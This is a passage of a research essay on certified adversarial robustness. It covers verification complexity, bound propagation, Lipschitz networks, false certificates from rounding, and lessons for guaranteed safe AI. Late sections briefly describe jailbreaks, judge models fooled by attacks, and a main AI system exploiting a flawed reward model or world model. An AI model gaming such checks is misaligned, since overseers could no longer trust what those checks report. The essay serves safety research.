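At 8/255, the best network's accuracy under attack is 39.4 points higher than the student's certified accuracy. Under attack, the best network leads the teacher by 33.3 points, and the teacher leads the student by 5.3. The remainder, just under 1 point, is the student's proof gap (its accuracy under attack minus its certified accuracy). The 33.3-point gap reflects differences in size, data and design, but part of it is an indirect effect of requiring proofs. Interval bounds get looser with every layer, so developers who want certificates of this kind cannot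 simply train a network as deep as the best one.

### Exact verification

Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that exact verification of neural networks is NP-complete. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true, is also NP-complete. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and finding one for any of these problems would give one for all of them.

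*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a short translation from formulas into networks. The formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", all of which must be true. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause becomes four neurons. Together, three of these neurons add 1/3 to the output for every true term in the clause. The fourth subtracts 1/3 for every true term after the first. A clause therefore adds 1/3 if at least one of its terms is true and nothing otherwise. Soltanalian proves that inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the same inputs rounded to 0 or 1.

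For a formula with 100 clauses, the network's output reaches 33⅓ if some assignment makes the formula true, and otherwise never exceeds 33. Proving that the output never exceeds 33 therefore proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast solver for satisfiability.

Verification can be hard even when a network has only one input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that for such networks, with at most four neurons in each layer, deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete and deciding whether there is none is coNP-complete. A known violation is quick to check, but nobody knows whether the absence of violations always has a short proof. Approximation is also hard in the worst case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that approximating a ReLU network's largest output within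 any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

Networks that are hard to verify might still be unusual cases that depend on exact weight values. Soltanalian tested this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. For formulas with at least 64 clauses, the noise changes the right answer with a probability below 1 in 2,900, so noisy networks are still hard to verify in the worst case. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

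The number of unstable neurons explains the results in the table better than worst-case hardness alone, which can't explain them because the teacher and the student have the same size and design. A neuron is unstable if it is on for some inputs in the norm ball and off for others. An exact verifier may have to consider both cases for each unstable neuron, so 30 of them can produce over a billion combinations. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that training on intervals left about a third as many unstable neurons as a leading form of adversarial training did. Training can therefore make verification feasible for particular networks even though the general problem is intractable.

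### How interval bounds widen

Incomplete certifiers avoid checking every combination by computing limits on each neuron's value. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest values each neuron could take.

Suppose a network has two neurons in each layer, its inputs u and v both lie between −1 and 1, and constant offsets keep every neuron switched on. Leaving out the offsets, the first layer computes s = u + v and d = u − v, which both lie between −2 and 2. The second layer computes (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2, and interval arithmetic gives each a range from −2 to 2. But these expressions equal u and v, so their true ranges are from −1 to 1.

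The two layers leave the inputs unchanged but double the width of the intervals. The calculation goes wrong because it treats s and d as independent, when s can equal 2 only if u and v are both 1, and then d is 0. Repeating the two layers ten times makes the intervals 1,024 times too wide.

This exponential growth with depth is one reason researchers who train on intervals use shallow networks, and why some add width instead of depth. Training can also reduce the widening by favouring weights that cause little of it, but this restricts what the network can learn. In the *CTBENCH* comparison, a seven-layer network had 91.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. The same design reached 67.5% when trained on intervals for a radius of 2/255, and 48.5% for 8/255.

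### The barrier for convex relaxations

Convex relaxations are more precise because they keep some of the links between neurons. If a ReLU neuron's weighted sum z lies between −1 and 1, its possible outputs y form a bent line. The relaxation replaces this line with the triangle y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ (z + 1)/2. A certifier can then use linear programming, a fast, standard technique, to find a lower limit on the correct class's lead. The triangle also contains impossible outputs, such as y = 0.5 when z = 0, so the limit may be too low to prove robustness.

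In 2019, Salman and colleagues described a limit on methods that relax each neuron separately. Even with the tightest possible relaxation, these methods cannot give exact bounds for every ReLU network. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a stronger result by Baader and colleagues, that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any network that computes the larger of two inputs, whatever its weights. Interval bounds are looser than triangle bounds, so they also fail on this simple function.

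Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that the barrier remains even if the certifier relaxes all the neurons in a layer together. In their example, the first layer has two neurons with outputs a and b. Either output can reach 2 when the other is 0, but their sum is at most 1 when both are positive. The rest of the network computes |a − 1| + |b − 1|, which is at least 1 for any values a and b can take. But any convex relaxation that contains the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the expression equals 0, so the certifier cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Mao, Zhang and Vechev also show that the error can be arbitrarily large in other networks, and that relaxing any fixed number of layers together does not remove the barrier.

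A certifier can get past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases. If it handles a = 0, b = 0 and "both positive" separately, no case contains the impossible midpoint. Leading verifiers combine relaxations with splitting, which gains precision but can require exponentially more computing time.

Training on tighter bounds also doesn't reliably produce better networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes tighter relaxations as consistently worse for training than intervals, and cites research attributing this to sudden jumps in the training objective. The *CTBENCH* results are more mixed. Training with a hybrid of intervals and linear relaxations gives higher certified accuracy than intervals alone on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (57.1% against 56.0%) and on Tiny-ImageNet (22.1% against 19.8%), but lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (32.6% against 35.3%). A more precise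 certifier may therefore raise certified accuracy less than its precision suggests.

### Smoothing and the ℓ∞ norm

Randomized smoothing avoids all these difficulties because it never analyses the network's computation, but it works poorly for large ℓ∞ balls. For an image with d colour values, the certified ℓ2 radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) must be divided by √d to convert it to an ℓ∞ radius.

No better formula based on p alone is possible for Gaussian noise. One classifier that shows this adds up all the colour values and compares the total with a threshold. The smallest change that alters its answer shifts every value by the same amount, ε, in the same direction. The majority vote flips exactly when the size of this shift, ε√d, reaches σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Since p alone can't rule out this classifier, a certifier that uses only p can't guarantee a larger radius.

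For a 224×224 photograph, √d is about 388, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.2σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.8, nearly four times the full range from black to white. Because neighbouring pixels are similar, a classifier could recover some of the image by averaging. Averaging over 7×7 blocks would reduce the noise to about 0.54, the level that CIFAR-10 images require at 8/255, but would also shrink the photograph to 32×32 pixels. Smoothing may therefore still work on large photographs, but the classifier would lose the fine detail that made them useful.

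### What Lipschitz constraints rule out

Networks such as LipNeXt are easy to certify at any depth, but their designers have to restrict every layer to keep the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds close to the true bound. Suppose one layer stretches a single direction tenfold, and the next shrinks that direction back to its original length and leaves the others alone. Together the two layers change nothing, but the product of their bounds is 10. Designers therefore avoid such layers, even when their effects would cancel out. Computing the network's exact Lipschitz constant would solve this problem, but *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that computing it is NP-hard too.

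The restriction excludes many standard network components. Mangal and colleagues note that the usual attention mechanism in transformers has no Lipschitz bound. Residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input and make very deep networks trainable, have loose bounds unless designers use a less expressive linear version. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Lipschitz-based networks often underfit even CIFAR-100, failing to learn their own training images well. LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 57%, far below the 82.6% median of the published classifiers that Bunzel collected.

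### Why robustness is hard to learn

A perfect certifier would still leave the learning gap, partly because ordinary networks rely on features that an attacker can easily reverse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states an informal theorem that, for some kinds of data, one classifier is very accurate because it combines many weakly predictive features, while every robust classifier cannot use those features and is therefore less accurate.

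For example, suppose an input consists of 10,000 numbers that average 0.01 in class A and −0.01 in class B, with random noise of standard deviation 0.2. A single number is almost useless for identifying the class, but the noise in the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.002, so the average identifies the class almost perfectly. An attacker who may change every number by 0.01 can shift both classes to an average of zero. The two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

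Something similar seems to happen with real images. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The adversarially trained networks had lower average clean accuracy, by 3.5 to 17.5 points depending on the dataset and norm. Where the designs matched exactly, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points. These networks have no certificates, so the loss of accuracy comes from robustness itself, not from proof.

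Robust training also needs far more data and computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of size 8/255 depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of generated images. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from training runs less than a millionth as large. Their formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however much computation developers use.

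Scarce data also leads to overfitting, which lowered LipNeXt's certified accuracy at larger radii. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found that the published settings for certified training often cause overfitting too.

Some images are hard for every method. Mao, Balauca and Vechev tested six kinds of certified training on MNIST at radius 0.3, and 452 of the 10,000 test images were not certified under any of them. If the networks failed independently, the expected number would be zero. Most of these 452 images must be ones that the networks misclassify or that attacks can flip, because each method's proof gap is below one point, or fewer than 100 images. All six methods use intervals, so their proofs might share a weakness, but it could explain fewer than 100 of the 452 failures.

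A few images may be impossible to classify robustly because the norm ball is too large. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the team's best network, and judged that 727 of them, about 7% of the test set, no longer fit their original labels. Some were ambiguous, and others clearly showed a different class. If an altered image of a horse really looks like a deer, a certificate that the answer stays "horse" guarantees a wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the benchmark causes part of the shortfall from 100%, though the panel was small and some of the images may have been unclear before the attack.

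### The argument that accuracy and proof need not conflict

Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification are compatible in principle. They say the best-known trade-off theorem assumes that the same input can belong to more than one class. They cite Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that images of different classes lie well apart in real datasets. If images of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust at radius ε. Leino (2023) proved that at least one such classifier is then also easy to certify with a Lipschitz bound.

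A simple construction for two classes shows why such a function exists. Let A(x) and B(x) be the distances from x to the nearest possible image of class A and class B, and define the score as (B(x) − A(x))/2, where a positive score means class A. Moving x by a distance r changes A(x) and B(x) by at most r each, so it changes the score by at most r. For a genuine image of class A, A(x) is 0 and B(x) is at least 2ε, so the score is at least ε, and no movement smaller than ε can make it negative. The classifier is therefore right on every genuine image, and certifying it takes only one subtraction.

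Using this function would require a list of every image that could belong to each class. With only a training set, the same formula gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. Its certificates are valid, but it often misclassifies new photographs. Mangal and colleagues accept that an ideal function can exist without being practical to learn. They add that, according to Leino, a standard network needs more capacity to approximate the ideal function than to learn a robust boundary that no one can certify.

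Separation within a dataset is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the example with 10,000 weak clues, any two inputs someone is likely to collect differ by about 1 in at least one number, roughly fifty times the required 2ε. The dataset would pass the separation test, but no classifier could be robust at that radius because the underlying distributions overlap. Photographs are probably different, since people still recognise most of them after small changes. However, the 727 relabelled images are direct evidence that changes of up to 8/255 can alter the true class.

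The existence result therefore shows that certified accuracy need not stay low, at least at small radii, but it gives no reason to expect that training will find the ideal function. Results from trained networks are better evidence of what training can find. LipNeXt's gains from generated images and greater width suggest that part of the shortfall comes from too little data and capacity. But as LipNeXt grows, its clean accuracy rises faster than its certified accuracy, so scale has not yet begun to close the gap between them.

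### Which obstacles would recur

An obstacle is specific to norm balls if it depends on measuring input changes by distance. It is common to proofs about neural networks if it would arise for any property a verifier tries to prove by analysing a trained network's computation. It is common to machine learning if it would remain even if nobody wanted a proof.

| Obstacle | Where it applies | Reason |
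|---|---|---|
| Exact verification is NP-complete | All proofs about neural networks | The translation from formulas needs only a range of inputs and a limit on the output |
| Interval bounds widen with depth | All proofs about neural networks | Intervals ignore the links between neurons, whatever the property |
| Convex relaxations cannot always be exact | All proofs about neural networks | The barrier also exists for input regions that are not norm balls |
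| Training for provability lowers accuracy | All proofs about neural networks | Any verifier that relies on loose bounds favours simpler networks, though the measurements so far concern norm balls |
| Smoothing's ℓ∞ radius shrinks with √d | Norm balls | The factor comes from converting one distance into another |
| Lipschitz constraints exclude useful layers | Norm balls | A Lipschitz bound limits change per unit of distance |
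| Robust networks must ignore weak clues | Norm balls | The attacker reverses many clues at once by small changes to every value |
| Some norm balls contain images of another class | Norm balls | Distance is an imperfect measure of whether an image's meaning has changed |
| Overfitting and the need for more data | All machine learning | Every network has to generalise from examples, and robustness increases the number it needs |

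## The record as a proof of concept

Several of these obstacles stand in the way of any proof about a trained network, yet Hu and colleagues have certified image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters. An optimist can build an argument on that fact, with three premises:

1. For the property they cover, certificates ended the cycle in which each new attack broke the last defence.
2. Within about a decade, certification methods moved from toy networks to ImageNet.
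3. Researchers have proved more about networks they designed for proof than about networks they analysed afterwards.

The conclusion is that people can prove properties of learned systems, and can prove more if they build the systems with proof in mind. Mangal and colleagues defend all three premises, but only for robustness. Applying the premises to guaranteed safe AI is an extrapolation, and some support it better than others.

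### The case for certification

If a sound certifier has certified a norm ball, nobody will ever find an adversarial example inside it. Mangal and colleagues argue that this ends the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. Defences that rely on testing have no such guarantee, and their accuracy under attack can fall whenever someone invents a better attack, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with their attacks.

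Mangal and colleagues regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for using a network where security matters. They don't expect larger models to meet this requirement without special training, and the 2026 attacks on commercial systems suggest they were right.

They also point to work that proved safety properties of machines that steer by camera. In that work, a more accurate vision network gave a stronger guarantee for the whole system, and networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were locally robust. This work is the most direct link to guaranteed safe AI, because robustness contributes to a proof about what a machine does in its surroundings.

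### Designing networks for proof

Mangal and colleagues think certification is mainly useful when developers also use it in training. They cite the 2021 verification competition, where the best programs settled up to 80% of the problems for one small network trained on attacked images, and could need five minutes per problem. A Lipschitz certificate, by comparison, takes one run of the network.

GloRo, the older Lipschitz-based method, shows how a designer can build the proof into training. According to Brau and colleagues, it adds an "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 × L × ε. This class wins exactly when the top class leads by too little to certify radius ε. With L = 1 and a radius of 36/255, the "abstain" score is about 0.2 above the runner-up's. The network is then trained as usual to give the correct class the highest score. Because that score must now also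 exceed the "abstain" score, training pushes the network towards leads large enough to certify.

This approach has so far worked much less well for language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the attention mechanism and limited every weight matrix during training. With a Lipschitz bound below 10, their 145-million-parameter model correctly predicted 21% of the next tokens (words or pieces of words) in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of this kind. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, and dividing any lead by that number gives a certified radius of practically zero.

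Most of that enormous bound probably reflects a weak proof rather than a fragile network. On one batch of text, the largest value inside the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case the bound allows. Mangal and colleagues had hoped that Lipschitz transformers would "open the door" to security guarantees for language models, but at this size nobody has yet shown how to get a useful bound without losing much accuracy.

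### Certification at run time

A developer who runs the certifier on each new input doesn't have to assume that later inputs resemble the test set. But the system then needs a fallback for inputs without a certificate, as Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) point out in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*.

The value of abstaining depends on the fallback. A spam filter can deliver a doubtful message or hold it for a person to check. A car detecting obstacles can't wait for a person, so it needs a second system that is safe without the network's answer. Control engineers already use this pattern. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a verified backup controller overrides unsafe actions. The paper's monitor calculates which states the system could soon reach and triggers the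 fail-safe before the system leaves the region that its certificate covers. The monitor needs no access to the main controller, and it worked with little overhead in a case study of a satellite approaching another object.

An attacker may try to trigger the fallback. In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) forced leading certified networks to reject inputs that they would otherwise have classified correctly. Lorenz and colleagues achieved a similar effect by tampering with the training data or the model. In both cases the certificates remain valid, but the system stops being useful or shifts its work to a fallback that may be slower or less accurate.

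With a Lipschitz certificate, a developer can prevent small changes from forcing a rejection, but only by certifying a larger radius. If L = 1, a lead of 0.2 is enough for a certificate at 36/255, but an attacker who moves the image by that distance can reduce the lead by up to 0.2. The clean image therefore needs a lead of 0.4, which is enough for a certificate at 72/255. For the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt trained without generated images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.2% at 36/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. The share of images on which the system is guaranteed to answer correctly under such an attack is between these two figures.

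Fallbacks can also undermine the proof itself. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* describes a cascade of networks, each trained on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. The cascade returns the first certified answer. However, *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that certifying robustness this way is unsound. Suppose the first network can't certify an image, and the second certifies it as a cat. After a small change, the first network may certify the image as a dog, and the cascade then returns "dog". Each network's certificate is valid, but the cascade's answer has changed inside the supposedly certified ball.

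### Stable answers that are wrong

A certified answer can still be wrong, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives figures for how often this happens. The table covers four of the study's small networks, using ℓ2 certificates that assume exact arithmetic. The accuracies in the last two columns are calculated from the published totals. EMNIST consists of handwritten characters in 62 classes, and HIGGS is a particle-physics task with two classes.

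| Dataset | Radius | Share certified | Accuracy on certified inputs | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 99.6% | 70.4% |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 86.2% | 87.5% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 77.9% | 40.4% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.9% | 75.6% | 53.9% |

Of the certified answers, 22% are wrong on CIFAR-10 and 24% on HIGGS. Certified answers are still much more accurate than uncertified ones, consistent with the pattern Mangal and colleagues reported. Abstaining when an answer is uncertified loses little on HIGGS, where the uncertified answers are barely better than guessing between two classes. On CIFAR-10, it discards more than half of all answers, including correct ones for about 22% of the test set.

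### Detection without distinction

*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) calls one of its main objections "detection without distinction". A certifier detects whether a model's answer is stable near the input it receives, but it can't distinguish a genuine input from one that an attacker has already altered, because misclassified and attacked inputs can also be certified.

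Mangal and colleagues prove that a certified answer matches the answer for the unaltered input if the attacker stays within the certified radius. Their theorem doesn't solve this problem, because if the attacker goes further, the original input lies outside that radius and the certificate implies nothing about it.

In the earlier Lipschitz example, where L = 1, an image classified as "cat" with a lead of 0.5 has a certified radius of about 90/255. To get a certified "dog" answer at radius 36/255, an attacker has to erase that lead and then give "dog" a lead of 0.2, which means moving the image by at least 90/255 + 36/255, or 126/255. A certified false answer is therefore harder to produce than an uncertified one. But changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 levels out of 255 covers that distance, and few people would notice.

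The theorem is still useful where something other than the certifier limits the attacker. If a sensor's error can't exceed a known amount, for example, an engineer can choose a radius that covers it. On the open internet, nothing keeps an attacker within the radius.

### Choosing a scheme and reading its guarantee

Cullen and colleagues also object that practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing a certification scheme. Schemes differ in norm, radius, confidence, speed and clean accuracy, and a single score can hide important differences. One widely used score is the average certified radius over the test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. For example, a classifier that labels every image a cat never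 changes its answer, so its true radius on images of cats is unlimited, although it is wrong about every other image. They also found that existing training methods raised the average while making networks less robust on hard images.

Certified accuracy at a fixed radius avoids this trap, because the cat classifier would score only 10% on ten equally common classes. But it doesn't determine which radius a hospital or a carmaker should require. A developer of guaranteed safe AI would face the same problem when choosing an acceptable probability of harm, but with more at stake.

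Cullen and colleagues also worry that users will take "guaranteed" to mean more than the theorem proves, and that certification could become security theatre. On the CIFAR-10 figures, a user who took "certified" to mean "correct" would be misled by more than one in five certified answers. Mangal and colleagues state the guarantee and its assumptions precisely enough for a careful user to check them, but this helps only users who read the assumptions. "Guaranteed safe" can also be misread much more broadly than "certified at radius 36/255".

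### Rounding errors and false certificates

The claim that certificates ended the cycle of attack and defence assumes that certifiers are sound, but rounding can make them unsound. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that attacks can exploit rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, with success rates of up to 15% against a neural network. It proposed interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible rounding error, as a remedy.

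Many earlier certifiers estimated the Lipschitz bound with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping early gives a bound that is too small, and so a certified radius that is too large. After finding the flaws in GloRo's code, Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote a new certifier, described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), and proved the program correct with the verification tool Dafny. It uses exact fractions, so its own calculations involve no rounding.

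Murray then found that this verified certifier can issue false certificates, because the network it certifies still rounds its calculations. For ordinary trained networks, the counterexamples appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search of the test images at the standard radii found none.

The results were worse when Murray assumed an attacker controls the network's weights. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and changed the output layer to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect. But 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so the large values create rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified radius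 that the network classified differently. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

Murray's repair calculates how far rounding could move the network's scores anywhere in the norm ball, and requires the top class to lead by that much more. The new certifier rejected every false certificate from these experiments and takes only 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. Certified accuracy falls from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST, but from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's actual behaviour in higher precision before release raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%.

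Murray checked the theory behind the repair with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. The program certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and it rejects any layer with 2,048 or more inputs in that format. The layers of the billion-parameter LipNeXt are twice that wide, so the method could not certify a 16-bit version of the network.

Attackers and defenders are therefore competing again, over the software and arithmetic the proof depends on. Unlike in the earlier contest, each failure exposed a specific false assumption that researchers could then remove. Anyone who relies on a certificate must still trust everything the proof leaves out, including the hardware.

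### Few deployments

Certification has had little practical use so far. Mangal and colleagues concede that certified defences "are not widely adopted", and that developers willingly release networks with known adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues also consider the technology far from ready for use. The loss of clean accuracy remains a strong reason to avoid Lipschitz methods, although speed is no longer their main obstacle, given Murray's timings.

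Low adoption doesn't refute the claim that such proofs are possible, and the "(Yet)" in Cullen and colleagues' title allows for improvement. But because adoption is low, almost all the evidence comes from benchmarks. Nobody has a long record of certified systems facing real attackers, so it is hard to know how often the assumptions behind the certificates would fail in use.

### What carries over to safety guarantees

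The premise about attack and defence carries over to provable AI safety conditionally. A sound proof rules out every counterexample to the statement it proves, whether that statement concerns a norm ball or the release of a toxin. Attackers can still look for cases that the statement doesn't cover, or for false assumptions behind the proof. A guaranteed safe AI system would give them more places to look, because its proof would also depend on a world model.

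Over the decade in which certified robustness went from toy networks to ImageNet, the networks and images grew, but the property being proved stayed the same. It can be stated in one line and needs no description of the outside world. The record therefore provides evidence about how proofs scale with the size of a network, but almost none about how they scale with the complexity of the property.

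Design for provability is the most transferable lesson, since developers can choose a system's structure whatever property they want to prove. In a Lipschitz network, if no layer increases distances, the whole network can't either, so the designer can guarantee the property for the whole network by enforcing it in each layer. Many safety properties, however, don't combine in this way. An AI agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, but doing one after the other could leak the file. Developers of guaranteed safe AI would first have to find properties that they can enforce piece by piece and that together imply safety, and robustness research offers no general method for finding them.

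## The record as a warning

The simplicity of the certified property also supports a much less hopeful argument. If researchers have spent a decade struggling to prove something that fits in one line, they will presumably struggle more with safety. The argument runs:

1. Robustness in a norm ball has an exact definition, a clear score and public benchmarks.
2. Researchers have worked on it intensively for about a decade.
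3. It remains largely unsolved on hard datasets.
4. The safety properties of advanced AI are harder to state and harder to prove.
5. So nobody should expect proofs of those properties soon.

Prominent researchers have defended something close to the first four steps, but they were discussing adversarial robustness in general, not proofs.

### Carlini's advice to alignment researchers

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who helped break many of the defences described earlier, spoke to AI safety researchers in Vienna in July 2024. The organisers' recap, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), lists his talk under "Guaranteed Safe AI and Robustness", straight after a talk in which Stuart Russell called for formal guarantees. Carlini did not discuss certificates or proofs.

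In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), Carlini said the field had produced over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. The problem should be unusually easy to study, because an evaluator can search for adversarial examples with gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the network. Even so, published evaluations still contain errors. One defence from a leading security conference had 92% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. When Carlini ran its inventors' own attack on a subset of the images, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggested the attack was moving the images in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

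Progress in the best work had also levelled off, although the trend in 2020 pointed to about 90% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 2024. The plateau seems to have lasted, since the best network in Bunzel's 2026 survey dates from 2024 and reaches 75.3% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

Carlini told the audience that their problem was harder. An image classifier has a simple objective, but nobody knows how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even with such a function, an evaluator would have to search through text, where gradient descent works poorly because words don't vary continuously. Carlini advised them to avoid any safety problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial example problem. That warning doesn't apply to safety guarantees that don't depend on a robust network.

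### Toy problems and language models

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) develops the argument further. It describes robustness in an ℓp ball as a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved". That problem was useful because researchers agreed on what counted as an attack and how to score a defence. The paper argues that problems involving language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

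Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developer tried to block, show all three difficulties. A norm ball makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the picture, and a small change to the picture should not change that answer. Harmful instructions are unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on the prompts an attacker may try. Human attackers found worse failures than automated searches did. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and an attack may fool that model too. A defence that used the same judge as its filter would get a perfect score by definition.

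Rando and colleagues mention certified defences only briefly. They say that researchers could devise them for images because the allowed changes were explicitly defined and bounded, and that without such definitions there is "little hope" of building principled defences for language models. They also argue that if researchers can't make progress on carefully scoped, formal problems, they are unlikely to solve the broader ones. But they recommend studying more well-defined subproblems, as robustness research did with norm balls. A pessimist can cite them to argue that language models are hard to secure, but not as a reason to give up on formal problems.

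*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) independently reached similar conclusions and said more about certification. It argues that most certification methods either failed to scale to large datasets or required far more computation, and that the size of language models and the complexity of text add to the difficulty. LipNeXt, which appeared the following year, is an exception for images.

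### The added step to provable safety

These arguments support a forecast about provable safety only if we assume that a safety guarantee would require a proof about a large network, and that this proof would be at least as hard to produce as a robustness certificate. Carlini, Rando and Schwinn do not argue for this assumption, though other writers come closer to doing so.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that traditional verification already had trouble with ordinary software beyond several thousand lines of code, and infers that the same methods are unlikely to work on modern neural networks. Zac Hatfield-Dodds goes further in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calling model weights "completely intractable to reason about" and saying that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for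 verification tools. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's authors, counts this talk as one of the two most substantive critiques. The other is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, in which Dickson asks why nobody has yet proved that a drone can't crash.

Hatfield-Dodds's claim about size is right for general-purpose verifiers but too strong for networks that researchers design around a proof, such as LipNeXt. However, LipNeXt supports only one kind of proof, and nobody has built a comparable language model that performs well. Size remains a serious obstacle when the network also has a general-purpose design and the property to be proved is complex.

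### Whether robustness keeps up with capability

The slow record would matter less if AI systems became robust as they became more capable. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, warned against counting on this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Its main evidence came from KataGo, a superhuman Go program. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. A later opponent still won 76% of the time when KataGo searched 10 million positions, far more than the roughly 2,000 that are enough for strongly superhuman play. FAR.AI argued that much more advanced systems might also be excellent on average but easy to exploit in the worst case.

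The main concern in FAR.AI's essay was "helper" systems. Many plans for making an advanced AI system safe use a second system to train or check the first. A reward model, for example, scores the main system's outputs during training. If it gives some bad outputs high scores, training will push the main system towards those outputs. The essay gave a 20% probability that robustness would be solved before transformative AI, 45% that it would be solved afterwards, and 35% that it would never be solved. It counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures remained.

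A main system cannot fool a sound verifier the way it could fool a reward model, because the verifier accepts only valid proofs. But a learned world model could still have weaknesses similar to a reward model's, so developers who search for plans that it rates as safe might find plans that exploit its mistakes.

FAR.AI called for measurements of how robustness changes as models grow, and results since then have been mixed. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked language models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, most of which they had fine-tuned as classifiers. On film reviews, a strong attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, making a model about fifty times larger left it more vulnerable.

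Howe and colleagues then trained models on attacked examples. Larger models learned robustness from fewer examples but needed more computation. At every size they studied, the attack succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage. Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, noted in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024) that defence required orders of magnitude more computation than attack. That comparison somewhat overstates the defender's disadvantage, because a developer trains a model once, while the attacker in these experiments must repeat the computation for every input. Gleave also pointed out that more computation and data had solved other problems after a decade of failed research.

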